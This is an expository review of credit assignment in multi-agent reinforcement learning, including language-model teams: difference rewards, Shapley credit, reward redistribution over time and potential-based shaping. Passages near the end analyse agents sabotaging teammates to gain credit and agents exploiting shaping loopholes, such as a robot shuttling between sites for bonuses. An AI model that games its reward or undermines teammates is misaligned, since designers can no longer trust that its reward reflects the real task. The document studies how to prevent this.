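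Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with i's action replaced by a′)

Here s is the situation, a is the joint action, Q is the critic's prediction and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i would choose a′. The teammates' actions are the same in both terms.

Suppose A is equally likely to go to any of the three sites while B is at the first and C at the second. An accurate critic would predict 16 if A goes to either occupied site and 20 if it goes to the empty one, an average of 17.33. A then gets −1.33 for joining a teammate and +2.67 for covering the third site. The two rewards still differ by 4, but joining a teammate now brings a penalty instead of zero. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) traces this averaging to Wolpert and Tumer's "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with its own typical behaviour, so the designer does not have to choose a default action.

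COMA's credit depends on how accurate its critic is, and the critic may have to estimate values for joint actions that the team has hardly ever tried. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million possible joint actions (4¹⁰). Errors in the credit can also go unnoticed. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* warns that the usual checks do not establish whether the credit for each individual action is correct.

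### Rerunning the team without one agent

A team of language models often works in a short sequence, so rerunning the task is practical. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, proposed CCPO for a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver uses it to produce the final answer. For each question, the pair makes several attempts, and the Solver makes an equal number alone. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's solo score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets +1 when the pair is right and the Solver alone is wrong, 0 when both results match, and −1 when the pair is wrong and the Solver alone is right.

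The Solver cannot be rewarded the same way, because without it there is no answer. Its reward instead combines the pair's score with its own solo score, giving more weight to the pair's score when the Thinker has recently been useful.

Li and colleagues trained four models on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of their tests.

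| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, between 5 and 11 problems out of 500. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so its large gains and losses amount to four to six problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. With a different training algorithm and the Olmo 3 7B model, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, below the shared reward's 87.0%. CCPO also used more computation, because the Solver produced and submitted twice as many answers. The shared reward might have done better with the same amount of computation.

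It is also unclear why the counterfactual should help in this design. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score does not bias learning, because the Solver's solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. They also give a condition under which the subtraction reduces noise, but only compared with a shared reward that has no baseline. GRPO, the algorithm used for the results in the table, already subtracts the average reward of the attempts at each question. The Solver's chance of succeeding alone is the same for all of these attempts, so GRPO would cancel it anyway, leaving only the random variation in the solo answers.

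Suppose the pair succeeds on 70% of its attempts at a question and the Solver alone succeeds on 60%. The pair's score has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Subtracting an independent solo score adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which more than doubles the variance. A difference reward removes noise when the teammates' random variation is the same in the actual and counterfactual cases, as it is when B and C stay exactly where they were. CCPO samples its solo answers separately, so their random variation doesn't cancel out. The method also rescales the Thinker's credit and changes the Solver's reward, and its gains may come from those changes.

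### Masking one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP, which trains a larger team in which a planner breaks a question into smaller tasks and hands them to workers that search the web or run code. To work out a worker's credit, SHARP hides that worker's output, keeps everything else, and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Each agent's full reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid use of tools.

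This is a difference reward, although its name stands for a phrase that includes "Shapley". It removes one worker from the full team and does not average over smaller teams, so it would give 0, 0 and 6 in the three-robot example.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from MuSiQue, which require several steps of research. On 200 held-out questions, SHARP scored 50.76% and MATPO, a similar system that gives all the agents the same reward, scored 47.00%, a difference of seven or eight questions. Averaged over four sets of questions, SHARP scored 32.56% and MATPO 30.81%. On MuSiQue, giving individual credit only to the planner raised the score from 47.00% to 47.60%, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00%. Most of the improvement therefore appeared only when both the planner and the workers received individual credit.

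Hiding the workers' output one at a time nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. However, the trained team used fewer tokens, about 8,300 per question instead of 9,100.

Even after training, more than 80% of the calls to workers made no measurable difference and earned zero credit. Another 12.96% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.40% did the reverse. Some of the workers with zero credit were presumably useless. Others may have been like robots A and B, with two workers finding the same fact and neither getting credit for it.

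One of the paper's examples also shows that when the team's score is faulty, credit based on it is faulty too. Asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, the team answered that formal parties did not yet exist, as its search worker had found. When the worker's output was hidden, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this as a case of a harmful worker, although the worker was right about the history.

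### Fitting a model of the team's score

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra scoring. Its method is for teams whose agents act in a fixed order, each seeing what the earlier ones did. It collects a batch of ordinary attempts and fits a simple model that treats the team's score as a sum of contributions, one for each agent's action. It then has the current agents produce alternative continuations and uses the model to estimate their scores.

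An agent's credit has a direct part, for its own action, and an indirect part, for its influence on the agents that follow. Suppose a planner writes a detailed plan half the time and a brief one the other half. In the fitted model, a detailed plan contributes 0.1 and a brief one 0, while careful code contributes 0.6 and hasty code 0.2. The coder works carefully 80% of the time after a detailed plan and 30% of the time after a brief one. The direct credit for a detailed plan is 0.1 minus the planner's average of 0.05, or 0.05. The coder's expected contribution is 0.52 after a detailed plan and 0.32 after a brief one, an average of 0.42, so the indirect credit for a detailed plan is 0.52 minus 0.42, or 0.10. The detailed plan therefore earns 0.15 in total, mostly for its effect on the coder.

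To test sensitivity directly, Deshmukh and colleagues built a small artificial task in which they could calculate the correct credit exactly. With 16 agents, the average squared error in COSAC's credit was 30 times smaller than with a shared reward. They also measured how much reward the agents missed while learning. Teams of two missed slightly less with the shared reward (0.116, against 0.125 with COSAC), teams of four missed about the same amount with either, and teams of ten missed less with COSAC (0.102, against 0.125 with the shared reward). Individual credit therefore made little difference until the team was large enough for noise from teammates to matter. Learning also improved much less than the accuracy of the credit did.

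The next test used four small language models that answered science questions in turn. The reward was for each agent's own correct answer, for agreement on the correct answer, or for an equal mixture of the two. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the team's reward measured | Average in training, shared | Average in training, COSAC | Final, shared | Final, COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
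| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC's lead during training was 0.058 when agreement counted fully or by half, but only 0.019 when it did not count. In that last case the shared reward finished slightly ahead, though the difference is within the margin of error. A likely explanation is that when success requires agreement, the whole team loses its reward if one agent makes a mistake, so a shared score also penalises the agents that were right. The experiment used only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the agents initially disagreed about them, so the test favours a method for resolving disagreement.

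COSAC also learned faster on ten programming tasks, where four agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finished a program. Its average score during training was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for the shared reward. One task accounted for 81% of this gain, and the two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC added one small regression per batch and four alternative continuations per agent for each attempt, but no extra runs of the programs' tests.

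### The cost of credit in larger teams

Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible subset of the team, so they quickly take too much computation as the team grows. Three agents have eight subsets, ten have 1,024 and 20 have more than a million. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders in which the team could have assembled. With 50 sampled orders, a team of 20 needs about 1,000 partial reruns. They also suggest using Shapley values only in the later stages of training, and using them to train a smaller model to predict the credit. Their paper is purely theoretical, so nobody has yet shown that these shortcuts preserve the benefits.

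Removing one agent at a time takes much less computation. A team of 20 needs 20 reruns, which can run in parallel. Calculating credit for only some of the agents also saves computation, but *Who Deserves the Reward?* tested this with SHARP and found that accuracy fell as the share of workers receiving individual credit shrank.

Li and colleagues also tried SEPO, a method that needs no reruns. The Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. Each agent's base reward is +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings change it by less than 0.2. Keeping this change small makes sense because an agent could learn to rate itself highly whatever it had done.

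### What takes the missing agent's place

In principle, any fixed default action keeps the difference reward aligned. If the default for A is the third site instead of absence, A gets 16 − 20 = −4 for staying and 0 for moving, so the gap is still 4. But a poor default can leave more noise in the reward, and tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, may have no obvious neutral choice. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) picks the default at random from the agent's own stored experience, so it changes as the agent learns, and uses a critic to predict the result.

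A different problem with language models is that a missing message can put the remaining agents in a situation that never arises in normal use. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) studied a team in which several agents each cover one region of a medical image and another combines their findings into a report. The researchers tried removing one regional agent's text at a time and rewarding that agent according to the difference this made. They point out that the result depended partly on how well the combining agent handled the unfamiliar gap in its input, and they concluded that individual credit was unnecessary because a shared reward worked well. Avalon-M1, another language-model system, also learned without individual credit.

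Training agents to work both together and alone may reduce this problem. CCPO's Solver regularly answers alone, so its solo score is a more reasonable baseline than the solo score of an agent trained only with its partner.

### When the estimate is wrong

An estimate that is easy to compute can push agents in the wrong direction. COSAC's basic model gives each action its own value, but in the three-robot example the value of a site depends on who else is there. If all three robots chose at random, the team would average 15.6 when A went to the first site, 13.8 when it went to the second and 12.9 when it went to the third. The same holds for B and C. Adding up separate contributions would therefore make the first site look best for every robot, but if all three went there the team would earn just 10. Refitting the model as the robots changed their behaviour would correct some of this error,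 but only after they had made the mistake.

Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar failure in a two-agent game where the score depends entirely on whether the agents' choices match in a particular way. When COSAC used only the agents' separate contributions, it missed more reward during learning than a shared reward did (0.144 against 0.104). Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced this to 0.084. The number of these terms grows quickly with team size, so this fix is hardest to apply in large teams, where individual credit is most useful.

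A different mistake is to credit an agent simply for taking part in a success. In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language models that improve by editing their written instructions rather than the models themselves. They planted harmful instructions among these. An earlier method, which judged each run separately, gave some of the harmful instructions positive credit because they were present in successful runs. Their own method, which compares several runs of the same question, identified every planted instruction as harmful.

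In one example, the second agent answered "not mentioned" in three runs out of four. The first agent's search had found the relevant passage only in the successful run. The second agent had therefore responded correctly to what it was given, although it looked like the agent at fault.

Blame for a failure can be as hard to divide as credit for a success. If two agents each make a mistake that would ruin the result, removing either agent leaves the result unchanged, so both get a difference reward of 0. For failed runs, Yang and colleagues propose searching for the first message after which the team was no longer on track. A binary search, which halves the range at every check, can find it among 64 messages in about six checks. They have not tested this method, which needs a reliable judge of unfinished work.

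### Gaining credit by suppressing teammates

An agent rewarded for being indispensable may have a reason to make its teammates less capable. Yang and colleagues call this credit hoarding and argue that Shapley values discourage it, because agents get almost no reward for duplicated work and sabotage reduces the total to be shared. The claim about duplicated work is too strong, since A and B still get 5 each for covering the same site. Whether an agent gains from sabotage depends on how the designer constructs the counterfactual.

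Suppose either of two agents can do a job worth 10. One of them, the saboteur, can disable the other, which reduces the team's earnings from 10 to 8. The table shows the saboteur's reward.

| | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0 | 5 |
| Sabotage, with the teammate restored in the rerun | −2 | 3 |
| Sabotage, with the teammate still disabled in the rerun | 8 | 8 |

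If the rerun starts before the sabotage, the teammate does the whole job and the saboteur loses credit under both schemes. Yang and colleagues' proposal works this way. It replays the record only up to the absent agent's first turn, then lets the others respond afresh. If the rerun keeps the teammate's disabled output, the saboteur looks indispensable and its credit rises. SHARP keeps the other workers' recorded output, so it could have this problem if one worker could influence another.

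Restarting the task does not undo damage to what a teammate has learned. An agent that does all the work early in training may leave its teammate with so little useful practice that the teammate becomes lazy. Every later rerun compares the team with a weak teammate working alone, so the dominant agent earns high credit without having sabotaged anything in that episode. Yang and colleagues' other safeguard, a score for each message, does not remove this incentive, because it divides an agent's credit among its messages without changing the total. CCPO's reward for solo answers protects against the problem more directly, because it gives the Solver a reason to stay capable without the Thinker.

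## Does immediate feedback make a team learn faster than delayed feedback?

A difference reward measures how much an agent added to the team's score, but not which of its actions were responsible. If the score arrives at the end of a 500-step task, a single number may combine the effects of a useful action on step 20 and a harmful one on step 300. Earlier feedback should make these effects easier to separate. It usually speeds up learning, but its effect on the team's final performance is less consistent, and an early reward that measures the wrong thing can make the team perform worse.

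Researchers use several overlapping terms for rare or late feedback. Agents seldom receive a sparse reward, such as a point for each survivor that a team of rescue robots finds. A delayed reward arrives long after the action that caused it, and an episodic reward comes once, as a total at the end of the episode. A sparse reward need not be delayed, since the robot that finds a survivor may get its point at once. An episodic reward can also carry a lot of information, since a final score of 137 out of 200 is more detailed than a win or loss. These distinctions matter for methods that spread a final score over earlier steps, because such methods have no points to spread if the team has never found a survivor.

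Faster learning also doesn't always produce a better final team. In the football test of IRAT, agents trained on the plain team reward had caught up with IRAT's by the end of training, so a researcher who had stopped early would have wrongly concluded that IRAT produces a better final team.

### Why delay slows learning

Discounting weakens a late reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 500 steps later adds 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the return. Increasing γ to 0.999 raises this to about 0.61, but the return then also includes most of the value of rewards from hundreds of unrelated steps.

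*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting also gives more credit to recent actions, whether or not they mattered. If a robot unlocks a door on step 10, then wanders about and finds the reward behind the door on step 500, its last few steps of wandering get over 100 times as much credit as the unlocking.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) explains why both standard ways of estimating an action's value struggle with delay. Temporal-difference learning updates each step's estimate from the next step's, so information about a final reward travels backwards gradually. *RUDDER* proves that the number of updates needed to correct an error grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo methods wait until the end and average the complete outcomes. These averages are right in the long run but noisy, because they include the effects of every random event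 between the action and the reward.

In a team, the noise from delayed rewards multiplies with the noise from shared rewards. A single final score for N agents over T steps reflects N × T decisions. Suppose five agents act for 100 steps, and each action makes an independent contribution to the score with a variance of 1. By the same calculation as for team size, an agent whose reward includes k other contributions must try each of two actions 32k times to estimate the difference between them with a standard error of a quarter of a point.

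| Reward | Other contributions included | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward for each step | 4 | 128 |
| Agent's own total at the end | 99 | 3,168 |
| Team's total at the end | 499 | 15,968 |

The first row assumes that the agent can ignore rewards from other steps, which is safe only if its action has no later effects. Real algorithms also need fewer tries than the table shows, because they apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Still, delay is a bigger problem in a team than for a single agent, because by the time an agent has tried each action 16,000 times, its teammates will probably have changed their policies and many of its early results will be out of date.

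### Turning a final score into immediate rewards

A designer who only has a final score can still give earlier feedback by estimating when the expected score rose or fell. RUDDER does this for a single agent. It stores completed episodes with their final scores and trains a neural network to predict the final score from the history so far. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward for that step. If the last prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds the difference as a correction at the end.

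The same procedure can work on the three-robot example if the robots have to drive to their sites and learn their score only after five steps. The predictions here are invented.

| Step | Predicted final score | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | +3 |
| 4 | 16 | −1 |
| 5 | 20 | +4 |

The robots start with a prediction of 14, roughly what they would earn on average by choosing sites at random. Something useful happened on steps 3 and 5, and something slightly harmful on step 4. The rewards add up to 20 because the intermediate predictions cancel out, as *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains. If the last prediction had been 18, the correction would have added the missing 2.

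Since every episode keeps its original total reward, the best policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions are accurate, so that each reward captures the whole change in the expected final score, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The agent can then judge an action by the average reward that immediately follows it and ignore the other steps, as assumed in the first row of the earlier table.

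*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide an outcome between time steps, and proves that the redistributed rewards push the policy, on average, in the same direction as the original score. Any benefit therefore has to come from less noisy individual updates, which is a reason to expect faster learning toward the same goal.

If the prediction network received the whole situation at every step, it could predict the score from the robots' final positions alone. The early moves that put the robots there would then get no credit. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network mainly the changes between consecutive steps, so it has to remember the important ones.

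Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks with adjustable delays. It needed fewer episodes than the alternatives to reach 90% of the best possible return, and its lead grew rapidly as the delay increased. But they had designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In a fairer test, they trained the same learning algorithm with and without reward redistribution on 52 Atari video games. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and more slowly in 20. Its final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. It improved scores considerably in four games the researchers had chosen for their delayed rewards. In one of these, Bowling, it moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball.

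Redistribution also takes time to start working, because the network must first learn from finished episodes. The version of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* starts only after it has stored more than 256 episodes and recorded at least two different final scores, so it never starts if the agents always score zero.

### From one agent to fifteen

A team with late rewards has to assign credit over time and between agents at once, as She, Gupta and Kochenderfer point out in *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Some researchers treat these as separate problems. *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, proposes a different method for each.

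RUDDER is hard to apply to a team because the number of possible combinations of what the agents see grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) introduced AREL to address this problem. AREL uses attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. One part of the network compares each agent's current situation with its earlier ones, and another compares the agents with each other at the same step. The network then produces one reward for each step, which the whole team shares. It treats identical agents as interchangeable, so the six ways of placing three identical robots at three sites, one at each, count as a single pattern.

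AREL learns to make its rewards for an episode add up to the final score. Many sets of rewards would do that, including one that gives the whole score at the last step, so the training also penalises uneven rewards. In one test, the agents earned much less when this penalty was very weak or very strong.

Xiao and colleagues tested AREL with 15 agents on three simulated tasks: pushing a large ball to a landmark, catching prey, and covering a separate landmark each. The team received its reward only at the end of each episode. The underlying learning algorithm failed at these tasks when it had that reward alone, and so did a version of RUDDER adapted for teams. AREL earned the highest average reward on all three. It also had the highest win rate in two of three battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, and roughly tied with an earlier attention-based method in the third.

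The landmark task is a larger version of the three-robot example. In one run with three agents, two approached the same landmark, and AREL predicted a higher reward when one of them moved away towards another landmark. The local rewards described earlier give robot A no reason to make this move. AREL's network had learned to predict the higher reward from final scores alone.

These final scores were detailed totals, not just wins and losses. AREL doesn't help agents discover new behaviour, so Xiao and colleagues' results do not show that it would work when a team almost never succeeds. Its redistributed rewards also did not fully replace the original final score. In one StarCraft battle, the win rate was about 10% lower with redistributed rewards alone than with the best mixture of the two. The researchers do not explain this, but a likely reason is that the final score corrects some of the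 network's mistakes.

### Dividing the score between agents as well

*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) extends AREL to give each agent a separate reward. Its method, TAR², uses one set of weights to divide the final score among the steps and another to divide each step's reward among the agents. The weights in each set add up to 1.

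Suppose a team scores 20, and the weights for three steps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The steps then get 4, 4 and 12. If agent A's weight on the third step is 0.5 and the other two agents have 0.25 each, A gets 6 of the 12 and the others get 3 each.

*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, explains why the weights have to add up exactly. Methods such as AREL are guaranteed to preserve the best policies only if the network's predictions match the final scores, and no network predicts perfectly. Suppose one plan earns 20 and another earns 16, but the predicted rewards add up to 17 for the first and 18 for the second. Agents trained on the predictions will learn the worse plan.

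TAR² uses a network to produce a rough score for each contribution, then applies a fixed calculation that scales the scores to add up to the team's actual reward. If three contributions have scores of 1, 3 and 4 and the team earned 20, they get 2.5, 7.5 and 10. The total is always right, but the network's estimates of their relative importance may be poor.

Kapoor and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that TAR² preserves the best policies however inaccurate the network is. A correct total is enough to preserve them when all the agents share the same rewards, because each agent's return is then the team's score. When the method divides the rewards between agents, each agent's return is only its own share, and an agent may do better with a large share of a small total. In the three-robot example, the Shapley values had this problem: they always added up to the correct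 total, but A lost credit by making the better move.

The 2024 paper's proof relies on potential-based shaping, which rewards agents for changes in a fixed score of the situation and is known to leave the best policies unchanged. But the "potential" in the proof is a running share of the reward the team eventually receives in that episode. This share isn't fixed, because it depends on what the agents do later, so the experiments are better evidence for TAR² than the proof.

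### Changing only the timing

Most of these tests make it hard to tell how much the timing of a reward matters, because the methods also change what each reward measures. The 2024 TAR² paper includes a more direct comparison, in which five marines fight six enemy marines in a simplified version of StarCraft. The agents earn rewards for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle. Kapoor and colleagues gave one group these rewards as they were earned and another group the total at the end. They also tried redistributing the total with TAR², with AREL, or equally across all steps. They repeated the comparison with two learning algorithms.

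The original step-by-step rewards worked best with both algorithms, and TAR² came second. This is good evidence that the delay itself made learning harder, since the game and the total rewards were the same. TAR² recovered only part of the performance lost to the delay. However, the comparison covers just one battle, and the original rewards were designed by hand for this game. TAR² also worked better if the researchers trained its reward network for 2,000 episodes before using it.

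Dividing the team's reward equally among all steps did worse than TAR². If a team earns 20 in 100 steps, each step gets 0.2, so the team gets feedback throughout the episode, but that feedback does not distinguish useful steps from harmful ones. The weaker result suggests that early feedback helps mainly because it carries information about particular actions.

The 2025 paper reports that TAR² learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other redistribution methods in further battles and simulated football. In three football scenarios, TAR² matched or beat hand-designed rewards given at every step. Learned redistribution can therefore sometimes match a designer's immediate rewards, although it did not in the marine battle.

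### Scoring each turn in a team of language models

For language models, the usual choice is between an outcome reward for the finished answer and turn-level rewards for each message. Suppose a planner and a solver start with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. They exchange four messages and get it right, for a score of 1. RUDDER's method would reward each message according to how much it changed their chance of success.

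| Message | Chance of success afterwards | Turn-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner suggests a method | 70% | +0.3 |
| Solver makes an arithmetic mistake | 20% | −0.5 |
| Planner points out the mistake | 90% | +0.7 |
| Solver gives the correct answer | 100% | +0.1 |

If agents correct a mistake and then succeed, training with GRPO and an outcome reward would reinforce the mistake along with the correction, assuming some other attempts failed. Turn-level rewards would discourage the mistake.

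The obvious way to estimate these chances is to let the models finish the conversation many times from each point. *RREDCoT* (2026), which applies RUDDER's idea to the reasoning of a single language model, warns that doing this for every segment of text would be too slow for training. Fewer, longer segments would save time but make the credit less precise.

The estimates are also noisy. With 16 continuations from each point, an estimated chance near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of nearly 18. A message that raised the true chance of success from 50% to 60% would still get a negative reward nearly a quarter of the time. The outcome reward is less specific, but it accurately records whether the answer was right.

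*CREDO* (2026) trains a single agent to answer questions from a database of facts that change over time. The agent searches for facts, selects the relevant ones and reasons from them. It earns credit for finding and keeping useful evidence, in addition to the final reward. A team with a separate agent for each stage could use the same approach, although evidence that is useful to one agent may not help another that misreads it.

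In the Dr. MAMR experiments, giving credit for each turn's influence helped, while using scores from a separate model made training collapse. Both versions changed what the reward measured as well as when it arrived, so the results are weak evidence about timing alone. They do suggest that the effect of a turn-level reward depends on how it is calculated.

### When early feedback misleads

An immediate reward can be accurate and still encourage the wrong choice. In one of RUDDER's test tasks, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. An agent that considers only the immediate reward will choose one of these other openings and end with 50 instead of 100.

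Discounting can make this mistake permanent. The later reward arrives 18 steps after the immediate one, so the better opening is worth 150γ¹⁸ − 50, which is less than 50 whenever the discount factor γ is below about 0.978. At γ = 0.9, the better opening is worth about −27, and even an agent that learns perfectly will avoid it. The experiment used no discounting, so the better opening was always worth more, but the agents still had to discover that it led to the later reward. A good redistribution would move the 150 back to the second step, where the agent would see a gain of 100.

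Teams have another version of this problem, because an agent's action can change the situations its teammates face later. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that credit can be correct for an agent's current decision and still miss this effect. Suppose one warehouse robot spends ten steps clearing a corridor, which lets four others make their deliveries sooner. If the robot were rewarded only for its own deliveries, it would receive nothing for those ten steps. A final team score would include the benefit, but the robot would need many episodes to learn that clearing the corridor caused it.

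Learned rewards can also be spurious. If a network's predicted return rises from 10 to 11 and then falls back without good reason, one harmless action receives a reward of +1 and the next a penalty of −1. These errors cancel out over the episode but add noise to each step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list spurious rewards among RUDDER's limitations, and note that the method may not be worthwhile when the original rewards already arrive promptly.

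### Sharing with no immediate return

In some tasks, the benefit of cooperating is late and uncertain. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes one such task, based on Manitokan, effigies where Plains Indigenous peoples in North America left surplus goods for other travellers. Four agents gather berries on a 30-by-30 grid divided into quarters, each with its own type of berry. They can leave berries by some trees in the centre for others to collect.

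Each agent gets its own reward at the end of the episode, minus a small penalty for every step. The reward rises exponentially with the number of different types the agent has collected. If the reward doubled with each extra type, for example, an agent with all four would get eight times as much as an agent with one. Sharing could therefore make all the agents better off.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the agents for 7,000 episodes and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, but the agents did not learn to share. They dropped berries fairly often at first, but the rate fell almost to zero as they learned to keep what they picked up. They mostly stayed in their own quarters. Training looked successful by the usual measures, with errors falling steadily, even though the agents were settling on a poor result.

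Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to existing methods failing to assign credit over time. But they did not test a version with immediate rewards, so the delay may not be the main cause. An agent that carries a berry to the centre uses up steps, and it benefits only if another agent later leaves something it needs. Early in training, the others have not yet learned to leave things, so the agent has little reason to keep carrying berries there.

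Redistributing each agent's final reward over time would probably not be enough to fix this. When one agent leaves a berry and another collects it, the gain appears in the second agent's score. Moving the first agent's reward to an earlier step gives that agent no credit for the gain.

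## When does extra feedback along the way change what the team learns?

Most of the methods in the previous section took a final score and moved parts of it to earlier steps. A designer can also add new rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. These rewards are not part of the real task, so they can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Suppose a robot earns 10 if it drives to a site and stays there for at least 80 of its 100 steps. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 for every arrival at a site. A robot that drives straight to the nearest site and stays there gets 11. But if that site is five steps away and another is five steps further on, the robot can shuttle between the two, arriving 20 times and earning 20 without completing the task. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles exploited the same kind of loophole.

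A smaller bonus is not a reliable fix, because shuttling earns more when the robot has more steps. At 0.4 per arrival, shuttling earns only 8, so completing the task earns more. If the same robot had 1,000 steps, shuttling would earn 80.

### Paying for progress and charging for setbacks

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a form of shaping that closes this loophole. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). When a step takes the agent from s to s′, the added reward is

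F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Suppose the potential is 1 at any site and 0 on the road, and there is no discounting. The robot now gets 1 for arriving at a site and loses 1 for leaving it, so shuttling brings no profit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express this as a rule for the undiscounted case: the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop that returns to its starting point.

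The general argument adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next one contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the start and the end cancels in this way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final situation is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot affect this amount because it does not choose where it starts. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the policy that was best before is still best.

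In a task with no end, discounting also cancels the bonus. At γ = 0.9, the robot gets 0.9 for arriving at a site and loses 0.1 on every later step that it stays there. Discounted to the moment of arrival, those losses add up to 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, which equals the bonus.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the theory and explains that no other bonus for moving between situations is safe in every possible task. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

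### How the guarantee can fail

The easiest condition to break is that the potential must be zero in every situation that ends the episode. Suppose a robot can finish at a depot, which is worth 10, or at a lookout point, which is worth 6. The designer gives the depot a potential of 2, the lookout 8 and the start 0. Without discounting, finishing at the depot now earns 12 and finishing at the lookout earns 14, so the robot learns to prefer the worse ending. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no later step can subtract the potential added by the last one.

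Time limits make this mistake more likely. Training often stops a long task after a fixed number of steps, so an episode can end in a situation to which the designer gave a high potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the leftover term then depends on the agent's policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original one.

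The shaping formula must also use the same γ as the learning algorithm, and in endless tasks the potential must stay within fixed limits. The original proof assumed that the potential does not change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, relaxed this assumption, provided that the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a situation is the same as the potential added when it entered.

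However, if the final potential is set to zero and a task rewards only reaching a goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm learns from the rewards of individual steps as well as from totals. In GRPO with a single total per rollout, for example, all the attempts at a question start from the same text, so the shaping lowers their totals equally, and subtracting the group average removes its effect.

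The guarantee also does not cover learning speed. A potential that rises in the wrong places steers the agent in the wrong direction, and the agent then has to discover the mistake. The ideal potential is the true value of each situation, which is the return the best policy would earn from there. The agent could then choose well by looking only at the next reward, as it could with a perfect redistribution of the final score, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

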